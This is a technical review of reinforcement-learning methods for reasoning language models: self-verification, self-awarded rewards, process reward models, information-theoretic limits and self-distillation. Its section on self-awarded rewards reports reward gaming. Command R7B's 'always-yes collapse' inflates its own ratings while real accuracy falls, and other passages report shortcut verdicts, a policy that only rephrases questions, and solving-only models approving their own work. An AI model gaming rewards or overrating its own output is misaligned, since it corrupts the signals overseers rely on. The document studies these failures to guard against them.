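The smallest model's results fit the claim well. Solving practice barely changed its judging accuracy, while judging practice raised it by nearly 17 points. The 7-billion-parameter model's results don't fit, because solving practice raised its judging accuracy by 4.4 points, almost as much as the 5.0 points from judging practice. The asymmetry is clearly not a general rule about checking solutions, but three model sizes are too few to tell whether it fades as models grow.

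These figures come from checking another model's work, so they measure checking in general. Chen and colleagues show training curves for how well the smallest model judged its own solutions. Its judgement improved greatly with practice at judging but not with practice at solving.

Liu, Liang and colleagues had already tested training models to judge their own solutions at all three sizes. They used PPO to train base Qwen2.5 models, which had not been instruction-tuned. They trained one version of each model only to solve problems and another with their method, RISE, which adds a smaller batch of judging exercises to every update. In each exercise, the model writes a critique of one of its own new solutions and then scores the solution. Its score must exactly match the one from the answer check.

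Solving practice raised the average accuracy of these self-judgements across five benchmarks from 20.2% to 26.8% for the smallest model and from 25.3% to 35.8% for the middle one, but lowered it from 50.5% to 46.6% for the largest. Joint training raised it to 74.5%, 74.3% and 69.2%, respectively. Solving accuracy was only 0.4 to 1.2 points higher with joint training than with solving practice.

This result may support the asymmetry less strongly than it first appears to, because most of the solutions were wrong, especially on hard benchmarks, and that can make raw accuracy misleading. A useful baseline is a model that gives every solution the same verdict. If it approved everything, its judging accuracy would equal its solving accuracy. If it rejected everything, its judging accuracy would be 100% minus its solving accuracy, provided all its answers were in the required format.

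| Model size | Judging accuracy, solving practice only | If that model approved everything | Judging accuracy, joint training | If that model rejected everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 26.8 | 24.0 | 74.5 | 75.6 |
| 3 billion | 35.8 | 32.5 | 74.3 | 66.5 |
| 7 billion | 46.6 | 41.7 | 69.2 | 57.1 |

The solving-only models judged themselves only 3 to 5 points more accurately than they would have by approving everything. The gap was small on individual benchmarks too. On MATH500, the largest model solved 74.5% of problems, so approving every solution would have made it right 74.5% of the time, and its actual judgments were right 75.9% of the time. This suggests that a model trained only to solve problems approves nearly everything it writes, although other mixtures of right and wrong verdicts could give the same totals.

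Joint training looks less impressive by the same comparison. The smallest model did slightly worse than it would have by rejecting everything, while the larger two did better by 8 and 12 points. Liu, Liang and colleagues see the large gains on hard benchmarks as a sign that the models recognise their limitations better. But on the 2024 AIME, the three jointly trained models judged 85.0%, 86.3% and 75.0% of their solutions correctly, when rejecting everything would have scored 97.1%, 92.1% and 87.5%. The best evidence that they learned to tell good solutions from bad ones comes from MATH500, where correct and incorrect solutions are more evenly mixed. They scored 75.9%, 81.0% and 83.8% there, 9 to 21 points better than always giving whichever verdict is right more often.

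Chen and colleagues' claim therefore holds up fairly well for a model's judgements of its own work and less well for checking in general. A model could get better at spotting other models' mistakes and still approve its own, which would reconcile the two sets of results at 7 billion parameters. But the teams started from different versions of the models and scored the verdicts differently, and these differences may explain the contrast instead.

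Neither experiment shows that the models learned much about themselves in particular. Practice on their own solutions also made all three of Chen and colleagues' models better at judging another model's solutions, so at least part of what they learned was a general skill. One finding by Liu, Liang and colleagues suggests otherwise. When they replaced the fresh solutions in the judging exercises with a fixed set from the final solving-only model, solving accuracy stayed about the same, but the model judged its own solutions significantly less accurately. Practice seems to work best on the mistakes a model currently makes. But an outside judge might benefit just as much from the same fresh solutions, and the team did not train one for comparison.

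Some of the skill may carry over into the model's ordinary reasoning. Liu, Liang and colleagues searched the traces for words such as "verify" and "recheck". After joint training, traces with such words were more common and led to correct answers more often, by 1.7 to 6.5 percentage points. One problem was to find the smallest positive multiple of 30 whose digits are all 0 or 2. The model trained only to solve problems answered 222 and checked that it was divisible by 2 and 3, but not by 5. The jointly trained model answered 2220 and checked both the final zero and the sum of the digits.

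### Alternating between solving and judging

If practice at judging improves solving, developers have to decide how to combine the two. Chen and colleagues compared three schedules against training on solving alone. The first mixes both tasks in every update, the second trains on judging for 400 steps and then on solving for 600, and the third adds a phase of judging after every few steps of solving. The figures are again average accuracies over the six benchmarks.

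| Model size | Solving only | Mixed in every update | Judging first | Alternating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 20.2 | 21.1 | 21.6 | 22.7 |
| 3 billion | 28.5 | 28.5 | 29.1 | 29.4 |
| 7 billion | 38.9 | 37.2 | 38.7 | 40.3 |

Alternating did best at every size, beating solving practice by 0.9 to 2.5 points, though for the 3-billion-parameter model it was no better than judging practice alone, which reached 29.5%. The schedule also needs extra computation for the judgements, and Chen and colleagues chose it by hand.

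LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601, a much larger open model with 560 billion parameters from the Chinese company Meituan, uses a similar idea. *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (Meituan LongCat Team, 2026) describes a verification phase that starts only when progress in solving seems to have stalled or settled into a local optimum. The model then judges its own recent traces, emphasising difficult cases. The team ties the influence of these judgements to the quality of the traces, so that the model can't benefit from shortcuts that don't improve its solving.

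Rewarding a model's judgements of its own work could plausibly help when the model has stalled. As with GRPO, the attempts at a problem produce no update if they all fail. The model's judgements of those attempts can still differ, in which case the correct ones earn more reward and the weights change. But a shortcut is also easiest on these problems, because the model can answer "incorrect" every time and be right. Chen and colleagues avoided this by discarding such problems.

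The LongCat team say that the verification phase made training converge faster and improved the model's problem-solving, but they don't quantify either effect. Their report also doesn't independently confirm Chen and colleagues' findings, because several of Chen's co-authors work at Meituan, which develops LongCat. The best controlled evidence for practice at judging still comes from models of 7 billion parameters or fewer.

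A model can also learn from its own written criticism. In one experiment in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026), the model writes feedback on its attempt, revises the attempt, and trains on its own corrections without seeing a reference solution. This raised the model's two reported scores to 29.8 and 39.4, compared with 23.7 and 30.4 for a model trained on outcome rewards until it stopped improving. Unlike the generative critic's written analysis, this criticism is part of the text the policy continues from.

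### When the verdict is the reward

Self-awarded rewards are much riskier, because the model has two ways to earn more. If ρ is the verdict and the same weights θ produce both the response and the verdict, the average reward is

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\rho_\theta(x, y)\right]$$

and by the product rule its gradient has two parts:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\rho_\theta(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \rho_\theta(x,y)\right]$$

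The first part makes well-rated responses more likely, and the second makes the ratings of existing responses more generous. With an outside judge, the second part is zero because updating the policy does not change the judge. When the policy and the judge share weights, nothing in the objective favours improving responses over rating them more generously.

Dash and colleagues trained Command R7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Cohere, to follow instructions, using the model's own verdicts as the reward. They measured progress on IFEval, a benchmark of 541 prompts with requirements that a program can check, such as length limits and compulsory keywords. They used the program only to evaluate the results. By step 400, accuracy had fallen from 73.9% to 55.1%, while the reward the model gave itself had risen.

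The team calls this *always-yes collapse*. The model approves almost every response on every checklist item, so good and bad responses earn the same reward and it can no longer learn from the difference. Dash and colleagues attribute the collapse to shared biases as well as shared weights. A model may be most likely to overrate the responses it finds easiest to write, so a judge that is accurate on a standard test set can still be too lenient on its own output. The solving-only models in Liu, Liang and colleagues' experiments seem to have been similarly lenient, even though they were not rewarded for their verdicts.

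Another of the team's experiments helps separate these causes. They used the initial policy as the judge and kept the judge's weights fixed during training. After 200 steps, the trained model scored 73.83%, almost exactly where it began, so training with a lenient but fixed judge neither noticeably helped nor harmed it. This suggests that the damage in the other run came mainly from letting the judge change along with the policy, although the two runs had different lengths.

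The remedy has several parts:

- The model judges each checklist item several times, and the item passes only if at least 75% of the verdicts are "yes".
- The model also trains as a judge on examples with known labels, which the team calls gold examples.
- Recent responses are added to this judging practice when the votes are fairly clear. An item becomes a positive example if at least 75% of the votes approve it and a negative one if no more than 37.5% do.
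- A penalty lowers the rate of "yes" verdicts on responses that failed the checklist as a whole but still received some approving votes.

With gold examples, three votes per item and a strong penalty, the model reached 74.8% on IFEval. A weaker penalty gave 75.6%, probably because the strong one also suppressed deserved approvals. Adding the model's recent responses raised the score to 76.3%, and using eight votes instead of three raised it to 77.0%.

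The full remedy therefore turned a loss into a gain of about 3 points, but these runs lasted only 100 steps, while the collapse unfolded over 400. They may have ended before a slower drift towards approval could appear. The method also trains the model on gold examples with checked verdicts so that it can be trusted to award its own rewards, which brings back the outside check that self-awarded rewards were supposed to make unnecessary.

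The policy scored higher with outside judges. It reached 84.2% after 500 steps with OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, and 85.0% with the larger GPT-OSS-120B. Those runs were five times as long as the self-judged run that reached 77.0%, so the gap may partly reflect the extra training. Training with outside judges also needed no special protection against collapse.

In the same experiments, detailed verdicts helped when the outside judge was the smaller model, but not when it was the larger one. With the smaller judge, training on checklists led to a score of 84.2% on IFEval, compared with 80.8% for training on a single verdict per response. With the larger judge, the single verdict was slightly ahead, at 85.6% against 85.0%. When the smaller judge rated whole responses, it approved only 48% of those that met every requirement, but when it rated one requirement at a time, it recognised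 87% of those that were met. Averaging over several items also cancels some of the judge's random errors, but not a tendency to approve everything, because that error goes in the same direction on every item.

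## Do step-level signals contain information that outcomes lack?

A PRM or a critic gives one attempt dozens or thousands of scores, while an answer check gives it a single 1 or 0. The additional scores contain more information than the answer checks only if something other than those checks went into making them.

### Counting the bits

Information theory measures a signal by the uncertainty it removes. If a policy solves a problem with probability p, the outcome of one attempt carries on average

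$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1 - p) \log_2 (1 - p)$$

bits, a quantity called the *entropy*. The policy in the algebra example succeeds a quarter of the time, so each outcome carries 0.81 bits. The figure peaks at 1 bit for even odds and falls to 0.08 bits for a policy that succeeds once in a hundred attempts. All eight attempts at the algebra problem supply at most 6.5 bits between them.

A yes-or-no label on each of ten steps raises the limit to 10 bits per attempt, and a 16-bit score on each of 1,000 tokens raises it to 16,000. But a random number generator could also produce 16,000 bits of scores per attempt, and the policy would learn nothing from them. A better measure is *mutual information*, the amount by which a signal reduces uncertainty about something else, such as which step was wrong. It can't exceed the signal's entropy and is often much smaller. Even accurate labels may contain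 little information. If the policy gets a routine step right 99% of the time, the label on that step carries only 0.08 bits on average.

An outcome also carries some information about steps. Four of the eight attempts get the sign right at step 6, and two of those succeed, while the four with the wrong sign all fail. Before we see the outcome, we have 1 bit of uncertainty about whether an attempt got the sign right. A success removes all of it, and a failure leaves 0.92 bits because two of the six failed attempts had the right sign. On average, the outcome supplies 0.31 bits about the sign, while a label on the step would supply the whole bit.

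An outcome reward provides few bits of information, but all of them concern success at the task. During pretraining, a language model gets feedback on every token, and most of it concerns choices that don't affect any answer, such as a variable's name or whether to write "so" or "therefore". The tokens that matter for solving a problem compete with all the others for influence on the weights. This may be why a capable pretrained model can improve within a few hundred updates on so little outcome feedback, although a model that had to learn language from scratch would need far more. An outcome reward can still mislead the model about individual steps. If an attempt gets a sign right and fails later, the failure counts against the correct step too.

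### Where the extra scores come from

The *data-processing inequality* limits what anyone can gain by reworking data they already have. If Z depends on X only through Y, then

$$I(X; Z) \le I(X; Y)$$

where I is mutual information. Here X is what we want to learn about, such as the policy's errors, Y is the data, and Z is anything computed from the data. Processing can lose information about X but cannot add any.

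An ordinary critic and an implicit PRM both learn from the policy's attempts and their outcomes. Their scores therefore can't contain more information about the policy's errors than the attempts, the outcomes and the network's starting weights contain together. The starting weights are important if the critic starts as a stronger model than the policy, because they then contain knowledge that the policy lacks.

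| Signal | Source of its information | Does it add to the outcomes already collected? |
|---|---|---|
| Critic or implicit PRM | The policy's attempts and their outcomes | No, apart from the starting weights |
| Reward for a checked verdict | The same answer checks | No |
| Self-awarded verdict | The policy's own weights | Nothing from outside the policy |
| Rollout labels | Answer checks on extra continuations | Yes, more outcomes |
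| Human labels | The labellers' knowledge | Yes |
| Labels from a stronger model | That model's training | Yes |
| Formal checks | The rules of the logic or puzzle | Yes |

Rollouts do add information, because each one is a new attempt with its own answer check. Eight continuations from each of ten steps give 80 more outcomes. Each outcome carries 0.97 bits where the policy's chance of success is 0.6, but only 0.29 bits after Model A's sign error, where the chance is 0.05. Rollouts are also more informative than ordinary attempts because of where they start. A policy almost never writes the same long prefix twice, so a thousand ordinary attempts may reveal little about step 6 of one trace, while eight rollouts from that step measure its value directly.

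Outcomes could locate the first error in a failed trace if every error were fatal and every sound prefix led to success. One rollout from the middle of the trace would show which half contained the error, and four rollouts would find it among ten steps. Real policies sometimes fail from sound prefixes and recover from bad ones, so the search needs several rollouts at each point. Subhnil and colleagues simulated this search on stored rollouts. It came within two steps of the point of no return in 80% of the traces that had one, but they had used the same rollouts to define that point.

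The correct answer contains more information than a check of whether a guess matches it. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so for a solver that considers every answer equally likely, learning the correct one provides about 10 bits, while learning that a particular guess is wrong provides about 0.001 bits. The πPPO critic sees the correct answer when all the other attempts have failed, and OPPO, which rereads each trace with the answer in the prompt, always uses it. Both therefore use information that a record of failures would not contain.

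The inequality doesn't limit how usable information can become. The outcomes of a million attempts might reveal that a policy drops signs in long equations, but the update after any one attempt doesn't draw on that whole record. A critic can be trained on the record and then use what it learned to score every new step. Faster learning is therefore weak evidence of new information. PRIME trained faster than plain outcome rewards, but its implicit PRM started from the same model as the policy and learned only from answer checks, so its advantage must have come from using the outcomes better. PURE used a PRM trained on human labels, so its speed-up could have come from the extra information in the labels, less noisy credit assignment, or both.

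Human step labels can contain information that no number of answer checks would supply. If a policy guesses the right answer and supports it with an invalid argument, the attempt and all its rollouts may count as successes, but a mathematician can still mark the invalid step.

### How one outcome can teach a value for every step

Labeling each of ten steps with the final outcome repeats the same bit ten times, but a critic trained on these labels can still learn a different value for each step. Subhnil and colleagues prove a similar result for a probe that predicts the final outcome from hidden states at every step. The proof below uses binary cross-entropy instead of the critic's squared error, and it also applies to a model that takes the text as input.

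1. Take one particular input, and suppose that a fraction q of the training examples with this input come from successful traces.
2. If the model outputs g for this input, its average loss there is −q log g − (1 − q) log(1 − g).
3. The slope of this loss is (g − q) / (g(1 − g)), which is negative when g is below q and positive when g is above it. The loss is therefore smallest at g = q.
4. A sufficiently flexible model can choose its output for each input separately, so the best model outputs q for every input.
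5. If the input is the whole prefix, q is the fraction of traces passing through that prefix that end correctly. With unlimited data, this is the continuation value.

A trace with 40 steps contributes twice as many training examples as one with 20, but this doesn't distort the result at a given prefix. A prefix has a fixed number of steps, so each trace that passes through it contributes exactly one example there.

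Hidden states need one more step, because two different prefixes can produce the same values at the layers that the probe reads. The probe has to give both the same output, and its best choice is their average:

$$g^*(h_{1:t}) = \mathbb{E}[\,Y \mid h_{1:t}\,] = \mathbb{E}[\,V^\pi_t \mid h_{1:t}\,]$$

h stands for the hidden states up to step t, Y for the final outcome and V for the continuation value. If two equally common prefixes have values of 0.6 and 0.05 but the same hidden states, the probe's best output for both is the average, 0.325. The probe can recover the exact value only if the hidden states keep everything in the prefix that affects the outcome. Subhnil and colleagues did not test this condition, and they point out that reading one token position at two layers may lose some of that information.

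The proof shows that outcomes alone determine the continuation value at every step, given unlimited attempts and a flexible enough model. Ordinary critics did little better than guessing whether a step had raised or lowered the policy's chances. Outcomes from enough attempts would have contained that information, so the critics either had too little data or learned too little from it.

A second result by the same team concerns labels made with hindsight. Such labels can add information to the training data, but not to the prefix that the model has to judge. The team's point of no return depends on the highest value the trace will still reach, which may be undecided when the policy writes a step. Suppose the policy could continue from step 5 in two ways, and its chance of success later rises to 0.9 in one but never exceeds 0.6 in the other. A function of the first five steps can't predict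 which will happen, whatever labels it was trained on. At best, it can learn the average.

### How many attempts are needed?

Even when outcomes contain the information, extracting it may take an impractical number of attempts. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove that learning a good policy from a dataset of attempts labeled only with their total reward is statistically no harder than learning from one with a reward for every step, up to polynomial factors in the number of steps.

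Their method fits a function that gives each step a reward, choosing it so that the rewards in each attempt add up as closely as possible to the observed total. It then fills in the missing step rewards and passes the completed data to an ordinary learning algorithm. With high probability, the error in the estimated average reward of any policy π satisfies

$$|J_{\hat r}(\pi) - J(\pi)| \;\lesssim\; H^{3/2} \sqrt{\frac{C \,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{N}}$$

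The left side is the difference between π's average total reward under the fitted reward function and under the true one. H is the number of steps, N the number of attempts, |R| the number of candidate reward functions, and δ the permitted chance that the bound fails. C, which measures coverage, is the largest ratio of how often π takes some action in some state to how often the policy that collected the data did so.

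For a fixed error, the number of attempts this formula requires grows with the cube of H, so going from 10 steps to 100 multiplies it by 1,000. This is an upper bound, so the number actually needed may be lower, but a result that holds "up to polynomial factors" still allows a large practical difference.

Totals are enough even though errors in the step rewards can cancel. For example, the fitted function might overrate the first half of an attempt and underrate the second half by the same amount. The proof relies on different attempts passing through the same intermediate state. What happens after that state doesn't depend on the route taken to it. If the fitted rewards were too high on one route and correct on another, the same continuation couldn't give accurate totals for both. So if the totals are accurate, the error up to a commonly visited state must be nearly the same on every route.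 The total will then also be accurate for a new policy that recombines familiar routes and continuations.

The theorem guarantees accurate totals for policies, which is all an algorithm needs to choose a good one, but individual step rewards can still be wrong. For example, the fitted function could move credit from step 5 to step 6 in every attempt without changing any total. So even where the theorem applies, we could train a good policy from totals and still not know which step was wrong.

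Several of its assumptions fit language models poorly:

- The data are a fixed set of independent attempts by one policy, while reinforcement learning on reasoning keeps collecting new attempts from a changing policy.
- The set of candidate reward functions has to include the true one.
- The total has to be the sum of the step rewards. For a problem with an answer check, we can satisfy this by giving every step a reward of 0 except the last, but then the step rewards contain nothing that the outcome lacks. Labels for validity don't fit this scheme. An attempt with nine valid steps and one sign error would get a total of 9, while its outcome is 0.
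- Coverage has to be good, which is difficult when the state is the whole text so far.

Two texts that differ in their first line can never become identical later, so the argument about shared states no longer helps. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this when they apply their result to preference training token by token, where coverage of states reduces to coverage of whole attempts. The coefficient C can then grow exponentially with the number of steps. Suppose the old policy makes a good choice at each step with probability 0.5 and the new one does so with probability 0.9. Each good choice is 1.8 times as likely under the new policy, so an attempt with only good choices is 357 times as likely after 10 steps and more than 10²⁵ times as likely after 100, which makes the bound useless in practice.

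For PRMs, the theorem is mainly about step rewards that are parts of the final reward. It does not cover labels that use a separate standard, such as validity. Jia and colleagues suggest that any observed advantage of process supervision probably comes from limitations of the learning algorithms. This seems plausible for scores derived from outcomes, but their theorem gives no reason to think it is also true for human labels.

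They also show that progress under *any* policy μ is a safe reward in theory. In text generation, the changes in μ's chance of success over an attempt add up to the final reward minus μ's chance of success at the start. The trained policy can't affect that starting chance, so the policy with the best average progress also has the best average outcome.

This result supports Setlur and colleagues' use of a separate prover to measure progress, as long as the measurements are accurate. Jia and colleagues prove that the same guarantee does not hold when the reward is μ's probability of success itself. When Setlur and colleagues used that reward, their policy learned only to rephrase the question.

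### A claimed advantage for step labels

*The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, 2026), a doctoral thesis at the University of Hong Kong, claims that process supervision reduces the number of examples needed to train a verifier, which judges whether a chain of n reasoning steps reaches the right answer. According to the thesis, labels on final answers require n / ln n times as many examples as labels on steps, which would be 6.7 times as many for 20 steps and 21.7 times as many for 100.

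The claim depends on a condition called *chain non-redundancy*. It holds if two models in the class under study can produce the same distribution of final answers while reasoning differently. Most realistic classes of models would probably meet it, but the proof does not establish the claimed factor even when the condition holds. The theorem offers these two bounds on the verifier's error after T examples:

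$$\text{step labels: error} \le \frac{d\,n \ln(T/n)}{T} \qquad\quad \text{final labels: error} \ge \frac{d\,n \ln T}{T}$$

The number d measures how complex the class of models is. Dividing the second bound by the first gives ln T / ln(T/n). With n = 20 steps and T = 10,000 examples, this ratio is about 1.5, and it approaches 1 as the number of examples grows, so the bounds do not imply a factor of n / ln n.

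The bounds in the appendix's longer proof imply only that the error with final labels is at least 1 / ln T times the error with step labels, up to constants, where T is the number of examples. This would allow final labels to be *better* than step labels. The appendix nevertheless concludes that the ratio is T / ln T, which does not depend on the number of steps. The proof also relies on a family of models that differ in which step tends to fail but give the same distribution of final answers. Guo treats these models as hard to tell apart by their answers, but in the thesis's set-up the learner sees the whole chain of reasoning.

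Guo's experiment deserves more weight than the proof. On MATH, with chains averaging 14.3 steps, final labels required 4.8 times as many examples as step labels. The formula predicts 5.4, or 4.1 after a correction for errors in the labels. The result suggests that step labels reduce the number of examples needed to train a verifier, but a measurement at one average length can't confirm the formula. A ratio of n / 3 would have fitted just as well.

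Guo points out that even a valid proof of the n / ln n factor would not contradict Jia and colleagues. The factor is small enough to fit within the polynomial factors that their theorem leaves open, and the two results concern different tasks. A developer cannot use either result to estimate how much an additional human label would improve a policy.

### Facts about the task and facts about the policy

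The origins of the signals suggest, as a rough rule, that outside labels mostly supply information about the task, while facts about the policy can mostly be estimated from the outcomes of its own attempts. For example, the standard for a valid step is a fact about the task, since it is the same whichever model wrote the step. How often Model A and Model B repair the sign error is a fact about each policy, and anyone with a program that checks answers could estimate it. GPT-5's estimates of a weaker model's chances of success also fit this rule, since they were less accurate than those of a critic trained on that model's own results.

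However, validity labels on a policy's *own* steps are a serious counterexample, because they can reveal its recurring errors, such as dropping signs in long rearrangements.

Outcomes could reveal part of this habit, but that would take more sampling. For Model A, whose chance of success falls from 0.6 to 0.05 after the sign error, four rollouts on each side of the step would give a measured drop of about twice its standard error. For Model B, whose chance falls only to 0.4, it would take about 48 on each side. The drop also wouldn't show that the mistake was a dropped sign. If a third model repaired every sign error it made, its chance of success would not fall, so validity labels would reveal the habit but no number of rollouts would.

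The rule therefore holds for the policy's chances of success but not for the kinds of mistake it makes. Identifying its habitual errors requires a record of its own steps and a standard for judging them. The labels in PRM800K provide the standard, but they apply to solutions by a version of GPT-4, so counting them would show GPT-4's habitual errors, not those of the policy that later trains on the scores.

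The standard can sometimes come from the policy itself, though. A policy may be able to detect a wrong sign when it rereads its algebra, even if it often writes one. It could then compile the tally from its own traces and judgements alone, but training may or may not lead it to do so.

### When dense feedback misleads

*On-policy distillation* gives more detailed feedback than any PRM or critic. The model in training, called the student, writes a trace, and at each token a second model, the teacher, computes its own probabilities for every possible next token. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, write the loss as

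$$L = \sum_t D\big(\pi_T(\cdot \mid x, c, y_{<t}),\; \pi_S(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

D measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are, and T and S mark the teacher and the student. The symbol c is the *privileged context*, material that only the teacher sees, such as the correct answer or a full solution. Ordinary on-policy distillation uses no privileged context, and the new information comes from the teacher's greater ability. In *self-distillation*, the teacher is a copy of the student, so the new information comes from the privileged context.

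A full solution contains far more information about a problem than a reward of 1 or 0, and self-distillation converts it into feedback on every token. Kaur and colleagues found that this training worsened all five models they tested, four from the Qwen3 family and one from OLMo, all of which reason at length before they answer. The teacher saw a reference solution to each training problem. The students' average scores on three 30-problem competitions fell by 0.8 to 6.4 percentage points, with up to 38,912 tokens allowed per attempt and results averaged over 16 attempts.

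With the smallest model, the team separated the effect of distillation from the effect of privileged context.

| Training of Qwen3-1.7B | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 37.2 |
| Larger teacher, same prompt as the student | 39.2 |
| Larger teacher that also sees a solution | 35.0 |
| Copy of the student that sees a solution | 30.8 |

Giving the larger teacher a solution turned a gain of 2.0 points into a loss of 2.2. The gain is small for 90 problems, and accuracy fell slightly on one of the three competitions. Still, the two runs with the larger teacher differed only in the solution, so the gap between them is hard to explain any other way.

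All the runs limited training attempts to 4,096 tokens, but this limit alone probably doesn't explain the damage to long reasoning, because the student of the ordinary larger teacher had the same limit and still improved. Giving the teacher only the final answer also did less harm at long lengths than giving it a full solution.

The harm appeared mainly when the token limit was high. With a limit of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, the self-distilled students did as well as the original models or better. At 32,000 tokens or more, they matched the original models at best, and their responses were much shorter. The teacher's responses were shorter too, but they remained accurate because it had the solution. The students learned to write shorter responses without having the solution.

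Kaur and colleagues also scored individual tokens in the same traces with two teachers, one with access to answer information and one without. In a trace heading for a wrong answer, the student wrote "But wait", a natural point at which to reconsider. The informed teacher gave these two words scores of −1.96 and −4.97. Each score is the logarithm of the teacher's probability for a token divided by the student's, so if the logarithms are natural, the teacher assigned "wait" a probability about 140 times lower than the student did. In another trace that reached the correct answer, a "but" got −12.70. The teacher without answer information generally supported such words.

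The trained models changed accordingly. The original Qwen3-1.7B wrote "wait" 3.85 times per 1,000 tokens. The rate was 3.79 after training with the ordinary larger teacher, but 2.54 when that teacher was also given a solution. Across the five self-distilled models, the rate of words that signal checking fell from 1.63 to 1.35 per 1,000 tokens, with smaller drops for words that signal backtracking or doubt. Such words are only a rough sign of checking, and Kaur and colleagues say they have not shown that the drop in these words caused the loss of accuracy.

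The teacher's probabilities make sense for a writer who has the solution and so has little reason to stop and reconsider. A student without the solution may need to reconsider, because its last step may be wrong. In the earlier example, the feedback could make Model B, which rechecks its signs, more like Model A. The feedback would contain accurate information about how to solve the problem and still train away a behaviour that protects Model B from its own errors.

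An outcome reward is less prone to this problem. If rechecking helps the policy reach correct answers, attempts that include it will succeed more often, and training will reinforce it on average. A privileged teacher's feedback doesn't depend on whether the student's check worked. The "but" received a large penalty even in the trace that reached the correct answer.

Self-distillation does not always cause this damage. Kaur and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on attempts written with its thinking mode off, then tested it with thinking on, and its accuracy stayed at 59%. On a number puzzle, two models without long reasoning improved slightly. Kaur and colleagues note that the developers of one self-distillation method have since switched off feedback on words of deliberation to keep training stable. *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (2026) proposes making self-distillation also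 depend on a critique.

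## Does the feedback become something the policy itself represents?

Feedback can improve a policy without teaching it to represent what the feedback measured. What the policy learns to represent depends partly on how the feedback reaches its weights. A PRM or a separate critic only sets the size and sign of each token's update. A critic that shares layers with the policy can also train those layers to predict success. A self-verification reward trains the policy to write out a judgement of its own work.

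### Scores from a separate network

The last layer of a language model compares the final hidden state h with a vector w_v for each token v in the vocabulary, and turns the results into probabilities. If the policy writes token y and that token has advantage A, the policy gradient pushes h in the direction

$$A \left( w_y - \sum_v \pi(v)\, w_v \right)$$

The bracket contains the chosen token's vector minus the probability-weighted average of all token vectors. The score enters only through the multiplier A. If a separate critic lowers its estimate from 0.6 to 0.05 at the sign error, the advantage is −0.55. The update makes the wrong sign less likely, and would be the same if a PRM or a random number generator had supplied the −0.55. The policy doesn't receive either of the critic's estimates, and its training never compares its own predictions with them.

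*T1* (2026) describes this arrangement at a large scale. The policy, an agent for long tasks in a computer terminal, has 122 billion parameters, and the critic is a separate network of the same size. At each step the critic trains first, then passes on the values it computed before that update. The two networks take turns on the same hardware, but the critic affects the policy only through advantages computed from those values.

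A policy trained this way may still learn to represent its errors internally if doing so helps it choose tokens. Suppose rechecking a line is worthwhile when the line contains a sign error but wastes tokens when the sign is correct. Training then favours hidden states that differ between the two cases, because the policy can't recheck selectively without them. An outcome reward also favours this difference, but with a noisier training signal.

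The policy has less need to represent its overall chance of success. Its choice of the next token depends on how the options compare, and adding the same amount to the value of every option doesn't change that comparison. If "2x = 6" is the right next line, it is right whether the policy's chance of solving the problem is 0.6 or 0.9.

Some methods from robot control, such as soft actor-critic, backpropagate through the critic during training. The policy therefore learns how to change its action to raise the critic's estimate, instead of only receiving a number that scales its update. Yang and colleagues describe this approach as unexplored for language models, where existing methods use the critic only to reduce noise in the updates.

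### A critic on the policy's own layers

Developers can also build a critic by adding a small *value head* to the policy. The head reads the policy's hidden state and computes an estimate V = u·h + b, where u and b are learned. If the attempt ends with reward R, reducing the squared error pushes the hidden state in the direction

$$2\,(R - V)\, u$$

The direction u is the same whichever token the policy wrote. If the estimate after the sign error is 0.6 and the attempt fails, the push is −1.2u. Over many attempts, the shared layers learn to produce hidden states whose position along u tracks the chance of success. The policy's network then contains an estimate of that chance, which later layers or tokens could use.

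According to the overview *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the critic is often a value head attached to the policy when developers train language models on human preferences. *CLaaS* (2026) uses such a critic to train Qwen3-8B with PPO. Sharing layers lets the critic's feedback shape the policy's representations only if the value loss can update those layers. *ADAPT* (2026), which trains a multimodal language model to navigate industrial sites, blocks the gradient at the value head. Its critic learns from the policy's hidden states, but the value loss changes only the critic's own weights. Training the same model with and without this block would isolate what the value loss adds to the policy.

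Phasic Policy Gradient (PPG), which Cobbe and colleagues published in 2021, was an early attempt to share this information without disrupting the policy. PPG alternates between two phases. In the first, it trains the policy and critic in much the same way as PPO. In the second, it trains the policy's layers to predict values on a much larger batch of past attempts, using the loss

$$\frac{1}{|B|} \sum_{t} \left( V_{\text{aux}}(s_t) - \hat{V}_t \right)^2 + \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\left( \pi_{\text{old}} \,\|\, \pi \right)$$

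V_aux is a value head on the policy network, V̂_t is the target value, and B is the batch. The second term, averaged over the same batch, penalises any change in the policy's probabilities. The hidden states can therefore come to encode value information while the policy's behaviour stays nearly the same.

Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, compared shared and separate networks for the policy and critic in video games and simulated control tasks, not in language models. They argue that the two need different information. In one of their examples, an agent inspects parts on an assembly line and accepts or rejects each one. The policy needs only two internal states, one for each decision. The critic has to represent how many parts remain, because each correct decision earns a reward, but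 that number doesn't help the agent judge the current part.

In Procgen, a set of 16 games with computer-generated levels, separate policy and critic networks trained with PPO did better than a shared network, even one with four times as many parameters. The policy's representation also contained 37% more information about values when the critic was separate, even though the policy network received no gradient from the value loss. To explain this, Garcin and colleagues considered whether information from the critic passes into the policy through the advantages, or whether the critic steers the policy towards situations that contain more information about their own value.

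To separate these explanations, the team measured how much value information the game screens contained and what fraction of it the policy's representation kept. With a separate critic, the screens contained more value information, but the policy kept about the same fraction. The critic had apparently changed which screens the policy encountered, not how well the policy extracted values from them. The team concludes that advantages don't seem to transfer what the critic has learned to the policy, at least in PPO.

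Deliberately adding value information to the policy improved performance in PPG, where the second phase uses large and varied batches. But earlier work on ordinary PPO with shared layers found that agents did better on new levels when their value predictions were worse. Garcin and colleagues think this is because values are often specific to a level, so a policy that learns them from too few examples may memorise levels instead of learning a general skill.

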